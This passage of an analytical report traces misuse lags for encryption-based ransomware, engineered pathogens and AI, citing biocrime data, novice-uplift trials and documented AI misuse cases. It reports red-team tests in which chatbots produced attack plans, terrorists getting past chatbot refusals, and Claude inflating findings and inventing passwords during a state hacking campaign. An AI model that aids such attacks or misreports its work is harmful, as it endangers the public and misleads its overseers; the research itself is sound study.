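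FinCEN's totals come from reports by financial institutions and include attempted payments. The company Chainalysis instead traces payments to known criminal accounts. The table's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), and the earlier Chainalysis figures come from IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*. Orrick's *FinCEN reports significant increase in ransomware-related BSA filings in 2021* (2022) gives FinCEN's figure for 2021, which counts payments by the date of the report rather than the date of the attack.

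| Year | Chainalysis | FinCEN |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million | Nearly $1.2 billion |
| 2022 | $567 million | About $620 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $892 million | $734 million |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | – |

The FinCEN figure for 2022 is calculated from the 77 percent rise the agency reports for 2023. FinCEN's figures for its three latest years add up to about $2.5 billion, but the agency gives the total only as "more than $2.1 billion", so the yearly figures are rough. Chainalysis expects its figure for 2025 to approach or pass $900 million as it identifies more payments.

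Both series peaked in or near 2023, but attacks have kept increasing. The number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50 percent in 2025, while the share who paid fell to 28 percent, possibly the lowest ever. Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026) reports that gangs claimed 4,641 attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026, about 6 percent more than a year earlier, though some gangs repost old victims.

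There is no total for 2026 yet. Coveware, which advises victims, reported in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that nearly 80 percent of the incidents it handled in the third quarter ended without a payment. It also found gangs abandoning encryption and only stealing data. If that continues, much of what people call ransomware will misuse cryptography only to hide the criminals and move their money.

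Ransoms are a poor measure of the damage. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production in several countries and cost an estimated $2.5 billion, about three times the total ransoms Chainalysis has traced for that year.

### Delay caused by a missing complement

Strong encryption was free from 1991, but extortionists lacked a safe way to collect the money. Economists would call the two complements, because each makes the other more useful. Ransoms came to about a billion dollars a year eight years after CryptoLocker, but a forecaster in 2012 could have pointed to 21 years in which extortion by encryption had remained a petty crime, and might have concluded that the sceptics who dismissed Young and Yung were right.

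Most criminals lacked a convenient way to conceal their communications. Investigators rarely encountered encryption on wiretaps until ordinary phones and apps turned it on by default. Small drones followed a similar course, since armed groups had wanted them for decades and adopted them quickly once the Phantom went on sale. A long period without misuse is therefore weak evidence of safety if criminals are waiting for something that may soon arrive.

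The missing complement, electronic money, is easy to identify in hindsight, and several other things also changed between 1996 and 2013. In the mid-1990s the typical home computer was online only when its owner dialled in, and fewer businesses would have had to stop work without their files, so some of the delay came from a shortage of good targets. But at least this complement could be foreseen. Young and Yung had named electronic money as part of the scheme thirteen years before Bitcoin existed, although they couldn't have known when it would arrive.

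### Dates for concealment and extortion

The table starts with RSA in 1977 because Diffie and Hellman had described public-key encryption but had no working system for it. A few companies sold products based on RSA in the 1980s, but PGP made strong encryption available to the general public. Governments had hidden military messages with ciphers for centuries, so concealment by states has no useful starting date.

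The first extortion by a state was probably WannaCry, which locked more than 200,000 computers in May 2017. The American and British governments blamed it on North Korea. NotPetya followed a month later, and the same governments blamed it on the Russian military. It displayed a ransom note but was built to destroy data, and it caused billions of dollars in damage, according to CyberDefenders' *History of Ransomware*. Non-state actors had also caused more than $1 billion in damage with a single attack by February 2024, when the ALPHV/BlackCat gang shut down Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company. The attack cost the company's owner about $3 billion that year.

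| | Concealment | Extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration date | 1977 | 1977 |
| Availability date | 1991 | 1991 |
| First harmful use by a state | No useful date | 2017 (40 years; 26 from availability) |
| First harmful use by a non-state actor | By 1995 (18 years; 4 from availability) | 2006 (29 years; 15 from availability); 1989 if Popp's disks count, though they did not use public-key encryption (12 years) |
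| First mass harm by a state | No useful date | 2017, if NotPetya counts as extortion (40 years; 26 from availability) |
| First mass harm by a non-state actor | No firm date | By 2024 (47 years; 33 from availability) |

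## Biotechnology in state programmes and in terrorism

Governments have used disease as a weapon since the First World War, and a few private poisoners started slightly earlier. As far as anyone knows, they all used microbes and toxins found in nature. Genetic engineering has been possible since 1973, and the Soviet Union set out to make weapons with it almost at once. Yet there is no confirmed attack on people with an engineered pathogen, or disease-causing organism. Extortion by encryption stayed rare until criminals had a safe way to collect the money. Biological attacks are also rare, and many scholars think this is because the people who want to carry them out lack the practical skill. They disagree about how long that will last.

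### Sabotage and biological warfare

The German physician Robert Koch showed in 1876 that a particular bacterium causes anthrax, and by about 1890 universities and hospitals across Europe were growing disease organisms for study. The first known state attacks with such cultures began in 1915. Anton Dilger, an American-born doctor working for Germany, grew anthrax and glanders, a disease of horses, in a house near Washington. Dockworkers paid by Germany then infected horses and mules waiting to be shipped to the Allied armies. German agents also tried this in several other countries. The campaign targeted animals, so it hardly counts as misuse if the term requires harm to people. Nobody knows how many animals it killed, because disease was already common in crowded stockyards.

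The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned gas in war, also banned bacteriological weapons. Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor, reportedly took the ban as a sign that such weapons must be effective. In the 1930s he built up what became Unit 731 in Japanese-occupied Manchuria, where his staff killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments. From 1940 the Japanese army spread plague and other diseases in Chinese towns. An outbreak in the port of Ningbo in autumn 1940 killed about a hundred people.

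Estimates of the deaths from Japan's biological attacks range from thousands to hundreds of thousands. The Japanese army destroyed many of its records, and epidemics were already widespread in wartime China, so it's hard to say which deaths the attacks caused. The attacks were also hard to control, and during a campaign in 1942, Japanese soldiers caught the diseases their own side had spread.

Many more governments prepared for biological warfare than waged it. A count by the American weapons specialist Seth Carus, cited by the Combating Terrorism Center, found that no more than eight states had programmes at any one time between 1915 and 2015. Britain tested anthrax on a Scottish island during the Second World War, and the United States developed weapons against people and crops before President Nixon ended its programme in 1969. Neither country is known to have used biological weapons in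 war. Disease acts slowly and can spread to the attacker's own troops, so most generals had less use for it than for explosives. The start of a programme is therefore weak evidence that an attack will follow.

### The Soviet programme

In 1973 the American biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer transferred a gene from one bacterium to another, the first demonstration of genetic engineering with recombinant DNA. At about the same time, Soviet leaders approved a secret programme to apply molecular biology to weapons, although in 1972 their country had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. One aim of the programme was to make known pathogens harder to treat. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made medicines and vaccines.

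By most accounts, Soviet scientists helped to persuade their government to fund a biological weapons programme. Stalin's regime had suppressed genetics, leaving Soviet biology far behind the West, and military money offered a way to catch up. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned its true size only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. The Combating Terrorism Center notes that Western intelligence agencies also failed to identify the programmes of Iraq, South Africa, Chile and Rhodesia. Other programmes may therefore have escaped notice too.

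In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk and killed 66 people, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not acknowledge the cause until 1992. The release was an accident, so it was not misuse, although the anthrax came from a weapons programme.

Nobody has shown that the Soviet Union ever used an engineered pathogen against people. A forecaster would say that genetic engineering was misused within about a year if starting a weapons programme counts as misuse, but that it hasn't been misused in 53 years if only an attack counts.

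### Biological crimes in the twentieth century

In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) tried to list every publicly known case in which criminals, terrorists or covert state agents had used, acquired, threatened to use or shown interest in a biological agent. A revised 2001 edition covers the whole twentieth century. Carus investigated 269 alleged cases and confirmed 180 of them.

| Confirmed cases | Terrorist | Criminal | Other or uncertain | Total |
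|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired and used an agent | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired an agent | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Threat or hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 | 180 |

The 21 cases of use, some of which were only attempts, harmed 881 people and killed 10. Two cases accounted for nearly 93 percent of the victims. In one, a cult poisoned restaurant customers in 1984. In the other, a Japanese doctor, Mitsuru Suzuki, infected an estimated 66 patients and colleagues with typhoid and other diseases, apparently because he resented his treatment as a trainee.

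Ordinary murderers caused all ten deaths. In one of the earliest cases, in 1910, a man in Russia working with a doctor killed a Captain Buturlin with diphtheria toxin. That was five years before Germany's sabotage campaign, so individuals used the new bacteriology to kill before any state is known to have done so. A murderer needs only enough material to harm one person, and a doctor could get close to the victim without arousing suspicion.

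About 85 percent of the confirmed cases date from the 1990s, which Carus saw as an explosion of interest. Most of the increase came from threats and hoaxes by people the police never identified. Journalists and officials were also paying far more attention by then, so the count reflects fear of biological weapons more than the number of people able to make them.

Everyone who made somebody ill had at least basic scientific or medical training. As far as Carus could tell, none of them grew an organism that takes much skill to grow. He concluded that bioterrorism was unlikely but could have very serious consequences. He also rejected the idea that nobody would ever want to kill on a huge scale, since some of the perpetrators had wanted to and failed.

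### The Rajneeshees and Aum Shinrikyo

The Rajneeshees were followers of an Indian guru, Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had founded a commune in rural Oregon. In September 1984 members put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in the nearby town of The Dalles. An estimated 751 people fell ill and about 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. A nurse who ran the commune's medical services played a leading part. The group hoped to keep local people from voting in a county election, and the poisonings appear to have been a trial run.

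Health officials first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The attack came to light a year later, after the group's leaders fell out. If they had stayed on good terms, the largest biological attack in American history might still be recorded as a natural outbreak. Carus points out that the first official account of the attack didn't appear until 1997.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed about twenty people with sarin in 1994 and 1995, had tried biological weapons first. Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology at Kyoto University, led its biological work. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. In 1993, residents of a Tokyo neighbourhood complained about a foul smell from a cult building, but the authorities learned only later that it had come from an attempted anthrax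 attack. Tests on samples from the site eventually found only a harmless vaccine strain.

Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls the cult's biological programme the most extensive by a non-state group yet discovered, and concludes that repeated failures did not deter it. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, thinks that American officials who feared a biological attack by al-Qaeda after 2001 might have been more sceptical if they had known this history better. The argument is that a smaller group would have little chance if a rich cult with trained scientists failed for five years.

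Marshall and Juelich challenged that argument in November 2026, according to *ИИ и биотерроризм* (Ovchinsky, 2026), a Russian summary of their article. They argue that Aum's members had scientific degrees but may have lacked the particular expertise the work demanded. Secrecy inside the cult also kept knowledge from people who needed it. This is a fair objection to treating Aum as the best any group could do, because a better-run organization might have got further with the same money. But a secret organization will nearly always have trouble recruiting the right specialists and letting them talk freely, so some of Aum's problems would probably recur.

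### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades at an army laboratory, had sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence could not by itself establish where the spores had come from, so the case against him also depends on circumstantial evidence.

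If the FBI was right, the attacker was a lone individual who gained his skill in a government programme. He still counts as a non-state actor, but his case is weak evidence of what someone outside such a programme could do. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* calls the letters the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. They killed far fewer than 100 people, but they caused mass harm if harm is measured by cost. An FBI estimate put the damage at more than $1 billion, mainly because so many buildings had to be closed and decontaminated.

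### No confirmed attack with an engineered pathogen

The Rajneeshees, Aum and the sender of the letters all used natural or long-established strains, as did the criminals on Carus's list. Nothing published up to late 2026 appears to change this. Bergen writes that terrorists since 2001 have experimented only with crude unconventional weapons that killed few people. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, a Second Thoughts blog essay, describes weapons based on engineered pathogens as "unproven". *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) discusses scientists who had recently used AI to produce new viruses, and urges governments to build defences before anyone shows that such weapons work. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats a major biological attack with AI as something that has not happened yet.

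Engineered pathogens are therefore a censored case, with a lag of at least 53 years. A secret attack could have gone unrecognized, as the one in Oregon did for a year. Attackers may also have had no need for engineering, since most of them had enough trouble using natural organisms. In that case, the long lag may only show that people who couldn't manage the easier task never reached the harder one, and it doesn't show that engineering is especially hard.

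### How quickly laboratory techniques spread

Jackson, Sumner and colleagues (2019), in *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology*, tried to measure how long a laboratory technique takes to spread from specialists to people with little training or money. They used publications, company histories and course materials to trace 22 techniques, from protein purification in 1937 to CRISPR gene editing in 2012. For each technique, they recorded when other laboratories first reproduced it, when companies began to sell equipment or services for it, and when someone with no more than school biology could carry it out.

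The median technique reached another laboratory within one year. It took 12 years to become affordable to people with few resources, and 13 to become usable by people with little skill. For people with a bachelor's degree, it took about 7 years. Newer techniques spread faster than older ones, so Jackson and colleagues fitted a curve to the data and extended it to predict future techniques. They predicted that a technique introduced in 2020 would reach people with little skill and few resources in under 4.5 years, and one introduced in 2030 in under 3.5.

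The medians leave out five of the 22 techniques because the researchers found no evidence of unskilled use for them. Counting those five as not yet having reached unskilled users raises the median for skill only from 13 years to 15. The omission matters more for the forecast, because CRISPR, which took four years, is the only technique invented after 2000 for which they could date unskilled use. A technique invented in 2010 could show up in a study published in 2019 only if it had spread within nine years, so recent techniques that spread slowly were bound to be missing. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it minor, since the trend holds across the whole period. The trend does support their general claim that diffusion has sped up, but it is weaker support for a figure as exact as 4.5 years.

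In a published reply, *Democratizing biotechnology requires more than availability*, Beumer (2021) accepts the timings reported by Jackson and colleagues but objects to calling the trend democratization. He argues that democratizing a technology means giving the public a say in which problems it should solve and how it is governed. Calling wider access democratic also assumes that the technology is desirable, which people often dispute. Jackson and colleagues answered that they had used the word only in the dictionary sense of making something available to all. The exchange is a reminder that a technology can become widely available well before the public has decided whether it wants it.

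The study is also hard to use for estimating misuse because it did not try to measure how long unskilled people take to combine techniques. A weapon would require many steps to work together, whereas a school class that carries out one technique has a teacher, a tested kit and a harmless organism.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons, argues in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that materials and written instructions are not enough to make a biological weapon. She studied past weapons programmes and interviewed scientists who had worked in them. Much of their skill was tacit knowledge held by teams, and it was easily lost when people left or managers kept them apart. When Soviet managers set up anthrax production at a new plant in Kazakhstan in the 1980s, they sent documents and experienced staff from older sites, but the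 work still took years. On this view, a new technique that simplifies one stage does little to help an attacker who is stuck at another.

Others think technology is lowering this barrier. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center quotes Kenneth Wickiser and his co-authors, who argued in 2020 that engineering biological agents requires less education and skill as the technology improves. By the time the article appeared, children could buy a kit for engineering bacteria for $169. Even so, the article argues that amateurs lack the tacit knowledge to pose a serious threat, and that trained insiders and people backed by states are a greater concern. Bergen goes further and thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably enable well-educated terrorists to create pathogens.

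Jackson and colleagues' figures on commercial services are also relevant to this dispute. A customer who can pay a company to carry out a technique doesn't need to learn it. But the company's staff can ask what the work is for, and someone still has to make the separate pieces work together.

A lack of skill can't fully explain why attacks are rare. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer, and almost none of their holders has attacked anyone. An attack requires both skill and a wish to kill in the same person or group, and that combination has been very rare. If technology reduces the skill required, more people could carry out attacks even if the number who want to kill stays the same.

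### Laboratory trials with novices

Researchers have recently begun to test part of this dispute with experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and large language models (LLMs), AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language. The other 76 had the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human help in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus.

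Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks, a difference well within chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

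Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's side of the dispute can point out that about 94 percent of the participants failed, even with a laboratory and materials that a terrorist would have to find in secret. The other side can reply that a few novices completed the core tasks in two months without a teacher. So few participants succeeded in either group that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit from AI.

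Novices gained much more from AI on digital work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Those with AI outperformed those without it on seven of eight sets of tasks, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI systems often did better alone than with a novice using them, so part of the difficulty was getting good answers out of them.

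The contrast fits the idea that AI supplies knowledge more readily than manual skill. It also shows why a model's test scores are a poor guide to what people using it can do in a laboratory. Before the trial with 153 novices began, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems.

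These results go out of date quickly. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such experiments can take months to plan and run. The eight-week trial used the best models available in mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The trial is good evidence about novices using the mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a larger effect from the models of late 2026.

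### Dates for natural and engineered agents

The table separates natural agents from engineered ones and has an extra row for the start of state programmes. It uses 1975 as the availability date for genetic engineering because Jackson and colleagues found that companies were selling gene-cloning supplies by then. They date the technology's use by people with little skill to 1986, and counting availability from that year instead would shorten the minimum lag to 40 years.

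| | Natural agents | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration date | 1876 | 1973 |
| Availability date | About 1890 | 1975 |
| First state programme | 1915 (39 years) | About 1973 (within about a year) |
| First harmful use by a state | 1915, if attacks on animals count (39 years); otherwise by 1940 (64 years) | None known by December 2026 (at least 53 years) |
| First harmful use by a non-state actor | By 1910, individuals (34 years; about 20 from availability); 1984, organized group (108 years) | None known by December 2026 (at least 53 years; 51 from availability) |
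| First mass harm by a state | By 1942 (66 years) | None known by December 2026 (at least 53 years) |
| First mass harm by a non-state actor | 2001, by cost (125 years); none by deaths (at least 150 years) | None known by December 2026 (at least 53 years; 51 from availability) |

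## Recorded misuse of AI up to late 2026

People began to misuse modern AI almost as soon as ordinary users could get it. By late 2017, anonymous Reddit users were using it to make fake sexual videos of real women. Criminals, governments and armed groups have since used AI for fraud, propaganda, hacking and weapons work. As far as anyone knows, no group or individual outside a government has yet caused mass harm with it. In many of the recorded cases it's hard to tell whether AI changed the outcome, because most of the people involved were already doing the same kind of thing without it.

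### Threats that researchers expected in 2018

In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, AI companies and advocacy groups published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the ways people might misuse AI (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). It covered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, so its predictions ran to early 2023. They thought AI would do work that had required skilled people. More attackers could then reach more targets, and their attacks would be better aimed and harder to trace. The table lists their main examples with the first well-documented case of each.

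| Expected misuse | First well-documented case | Within five years? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices used for impersonation | 2019, fraud against a British energy company | Yes |
| AI-assisted propaganda | 2019, fake accounts with AI-made faces | Yes |
| AI-assisted surveillance | By 2019, face recognition used to track Uyghurs in China | Yes |
| Faked video used for political deception | By 2022, a false surrender by Ukraine's president | Yes |
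| Attacks by autonomous weapons | Possibly 2020, a drone in Libya | Disputed |
| Automated hacking | 2025, an espionage campaign | No |
| Self-driving cars made to crash | None known | No |
| Swarms of thousands of tiny drones | None known | No |

A list this broad was almost bound to include some correct predictions, so the order of events is more informative than the number of predictions that came true. Faking a voice or a face took only software, and an attacker who failed could easily try again. The physical attacks also needed hardware that few people had.

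The survey's summary listed manipulated video under political deception and did not mention sexual images, although these were already spreading when it came out. In 2019, the Dutch company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfakes (videos in which AI replaces one person's face with another's) online and found that 96 percent were pornographic.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence about any misuse of AI into three stages. At the plausibility stage, researchers ask whether a system can do the harmful thing even once. At the performance stage, they measure how well, reliably and cheaply it does so compared with other tools. At the stage of observed use, they look for people doing it and record what the misuse was, who was responsible and how often it happened.

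Tests alone can't settle the matter, because researchers often misjudge what attackers want. Goldstein and Sastry give an example from cryptography. In the 1980s, American government analysts feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

Plausible output is also easy to mistake for evidence of real capability. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students got chatbots to suggest four possible pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them, and policymakers took notice. But the exercise didn't test whether the students could have learned as much from Google, so it couldn't measure how much the chatbots had helped.

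Most public tests of chatbots on terrorism have the same limitation, which is that the requests come from testers rather than from people planning attacks. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots while posing as 13-year-old boys who were planning attacks. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). DW reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a monitoring organization, sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases and judged 32 percent of the results "genuinely usable". In November the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators, according to Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026).

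These tests are good evidence that safeguards often fail, but weaker evidence of danger, because a plan that looks viable to an investigator may contain little that an attacker couldn't find elsewhere, and the attacker would still have to carry it out.

Performance studies are rarer. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was one, and it found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, published a study with different results for some military and intelligence work. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that models could do some tasks that only scarce, highly trained experts had been able to do, such as locating people from fragments of information.

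### Fraud and influence operations

In 2019 the head of a British energy company transferred about €220,000 to criminals who phoned him and imitated the voice of his superior at the German parent company, apparently with AI. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including a senior executive, were fakes.

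Fraudsters had impersonated executives by email for years before they used AI. Careful employees protected themselves by speaking to the person before paying, and AI let fraudsters get past that precaution. AI's contribution is easier to see in this kind of fraud than in any other recorded misuse.

Propagandists first used AI to generate faces for people who didn't exist. In December 2019, Facebook removed a network of hundreds of fake accounts, many of which had AI-generated profile pictures. In 2020, people linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency used such faces for the invented editors of a news site called Peace Data. This meant they didn't have to steal photographs of real people, which investigators could have traced.

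Misuse of generated text followed once large language models became widely available. In May 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that five covert influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models. It concluded that none had gained much of an audience as a result. AI had made the material cheaper to produce, but researchers trying to learn whether it persuaded anyone face the same difficulty as those who studied radio in Rwanda.

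### Hacking by states and criminals

Early in 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had been using language models. The hackers mostly wanted routine help with research, translation and small pieces of code.

AI played a much larger role in an operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations, and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work, as SecureWorld (2025) reports. They breached only a small number of the organizations, according to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025). Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords that didn't work,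 so people had to check what it reported. State hackers had broken into such organizations for decades, and AI mainly increased the amount of work this group could do.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It states that the same method had spread to every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals.

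A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI to notice when security products had detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until they no longer detected it. Defenders have long slowed attackers by publishing ways to recognize their tools, and this automation could make that much less effective.

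Anthropic also describes criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, did nearly all the work in one part of that operation. Anthropic believes that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If that is right, AI helped the criminals considerably, although Anthropic could not observe how they would have managed without it.

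Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of someone illicitly copying a model's abilities. Its extra safeguards may be the reason, but attackers may have found the weaker models good enough, or Anthropic may have failed to detect some attackers.

### Software flaws found and exploited

Figures on software flaws allow a rough comparison between what AI can do and what attackers do with it. By mid-November 2026, organizations that track flaws had recorded more than 100,000 for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, published that month by the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent.

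The number of exploited flaws roughly doubled along with the number of known ones, even though the share exploited held steady. 1.4 percent of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, while the same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than about 700. The steady share therefore doesn't show that the new capability made little difference to attackers, but it's not clear how many of the additional attacks involved AI.

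The comparison may also understate the share of flaws recorded in 2026 that will eventually be exploited, because attackers sometimes exploit a flaw months after its discovery. So far, the figures do not show exploitation growing faster than discovery. They suggest that most newly discovered flaws go unused, perhaps because attackers already have more ways in than they need.

### Biological and conventional weapons

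Anthropic's September report also covers attempts to use Claude in biological research and in developing conventional weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that cases across the report had links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

News organizations described the biological cases differently. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, scientific researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". The New York Times used a more cautious headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). WDBO, an American radio station, reported that unnamed people had attempted research that could have led to such weapons, including by asking for help making a virus more harmful.

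The cautious descriptions fit the evidence better, since Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in each case, and nobody has reported an attack that resulted from these attempts. The attempts still matter because they suggest that some people want such weapons. Intent is uncertain in individual cases, though, because a scientist working on vaccines may ask some of the same questions as someone planning a weapon.

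### Terrorist plots and the Delhi bombing

For *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague looked for extremists who had used generative AI to prepare violence. The introduction mentions at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025, and then an analysis of twelve, without explaining the difference. Both figures would be correct if one of the twelve plots was older or took place elsewhere, or if "at least eleven" was a cautious count.

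Both numbers are small. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports that the European Union alone recorded 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, including those that failed or that police foiled. They killed six people, and none caused mass casualties. The ICCT count covers a larger area and a longer period, so AI probably played a documented part in only a minority of plots.

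That share will almost certainly rise, whether or not AI makes anyone more dangerous. About a third of the people arrested in the EU on suspicion of terrorism in 2025 were under 18, an age group that uses chatbots for homework and many other things. Police have also learned to search suspects' chatbot conversations. The fact that a suspect used a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it made them more capable of causing harm.

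An American soldier asked ChatGPT about explosives before blowing up a rented truck outside a Las Vegas hotel on January 1, 2025, injuring seven people. OpenAI said the answers contained information that was already public. The soldier had years of military training, so he may have had little need for the chatbot.

Reports of the Delhi bombing went further than the evidence. A car bomb near the city's Red Fort killed 11 people on November 10, 2025, according to IANS's *Red Fort bomb blast case*. In May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency filed a 7,500-page chargesheet against ten people. The Northlines reports that it accuses one of them, Jasir Bilal Wani, of searching YouTube and ChatGPT for information about building a rocket. The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026) quotes the agency as calling this a "democratisation of terror technology".

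But the weapon in Delhi was a car bomb, not a rocket. The group had also collected chemicals and laboratory equipment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Red Fort Blast*. Even so, an entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026), claims that the misuse of ChatGPT "directly contributed" to the explosion. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) also links the group's research with ChatGPT to the bombing. The chargesheet may support a narrower claim, that a member of the group consulted a chatbot about weapons. Counting cases from the database alone would give 11 deaths from AI-assisted terrorism, although nobody has shown that the chatbot's answers were used to make the bomb.

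### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

The most detailed account of an armed group's use of AI comes from northeast Nigeria. In summer 2025 and early 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement split into two rival factions. She published the study in July 2026.

Former members of ISWAP, the faction aligned with the Islamic State, said that foreign operatives came to train commanders to use AI between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Both factions set up special units to question chatbots on behalf of commanders. These units had five to 20 people each, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Trained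 members could often get around a chatbot's refusals. As with drones, the group gained much of this skill through its ties to other organizations.

The former members believed that AI had helped them. They described more powerful explosives, advice on captured weapons and attacks using as few as 20 fighters instead of 200. Similar accounts from two factions that fight each other are harder to dismiss than a single group's boasts. But the interviewees were recalling events mostly from 2024, and may have forgotten what else had changed when they credited AI with their successes. Juelich didn't try to measure how much AI had helped or claim that any attacks would have been impossible without it.

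Some of the advice harmed the group. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISWAP used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could cross defensive trenches. Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump. The Combating Terrorism Center uses the term "false affordance" for a tool that appears to offer something it can't deliver. An inexperienced group may be especially bad at recognizing one. ISWAP's commanders may still have considered the result a success, because eight riders made the jump.

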